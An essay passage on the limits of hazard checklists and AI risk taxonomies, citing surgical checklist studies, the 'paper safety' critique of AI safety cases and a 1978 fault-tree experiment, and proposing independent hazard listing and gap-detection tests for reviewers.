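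Some of the best-known evidence on checklists comes from surgery, although surgical checklists tell staff what to do rather than which hazards to look for. In 2009 Haynes and colleagues reported that deaths after operations fell from 1.5% to 0.8% when eight hospitals around the world introduced a short safety checklist. In 2014 Urbach and colleagues found almost no change in the death rate across 101 hospitals in Ontario, where it went from 0.71% to 0.65%. One plausible explanation is that many teams ticked the boxes without changing how they worked.

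The main objection is that a finished list makes people stop looking. Ziosi and colleagues repeat earlier researchers' warning that AI risk taxonomies reduce blind spots but can give a misleading sense of completeness when little data supports them. Slattery worried in ITPro's *MIT just launched a new database tracking the biggest AI risks* that decision-makers who rely on incomplete overviews may develop collective blind spots. His team also warned that its own repository might miss risks.

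Feakins and colleagues use the term "paper safety" for safety cases that only confirm a decision already made. They also report a broader criticism by Ryan Greenblatt, an outside investigator of the Hugging Face breach, who thinks that safety cases harm people's reasoning and that developers should focus on collecting evidence.

A 1978 experiment by the psychologists Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein supports the worry about false confidence. They showed people a diagram of reasons why a car might not start, and asked how often each would be the cause. Participants whose diagram lacked several major branches should have assigned all of the missing probability to "all other problems", but they assigned only a small part of it. Experienced mechanics also underestimated how much was missing. An assessor reading a hazard list is in much the same position as those mechanics,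 although the experiment didn't involve safety cases.

This is a better reason to delay showing people the list than to abandon it. The reviewers of DeepMind's safety case began by each reading it separately and noting their own concerns. They recommend that reviewers also work out independently how a system could cause severe harm, then compare their analysis with the developer's. The payroll company could similarly ask two engineers to write down hazards before they open any checklist.

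The company could also measure how well its reviewers notice gaps. It might remove ten known hazards from a copy of its list, give the copy to engineers who haven't seen the original, and count how many they put back. If they restored only four, the company would have good reason to distrust their approval of the full list. A score of ten would be less informative, because somebody had already thought of those ten, and any hazards still missing from the full list are probably harder to find.
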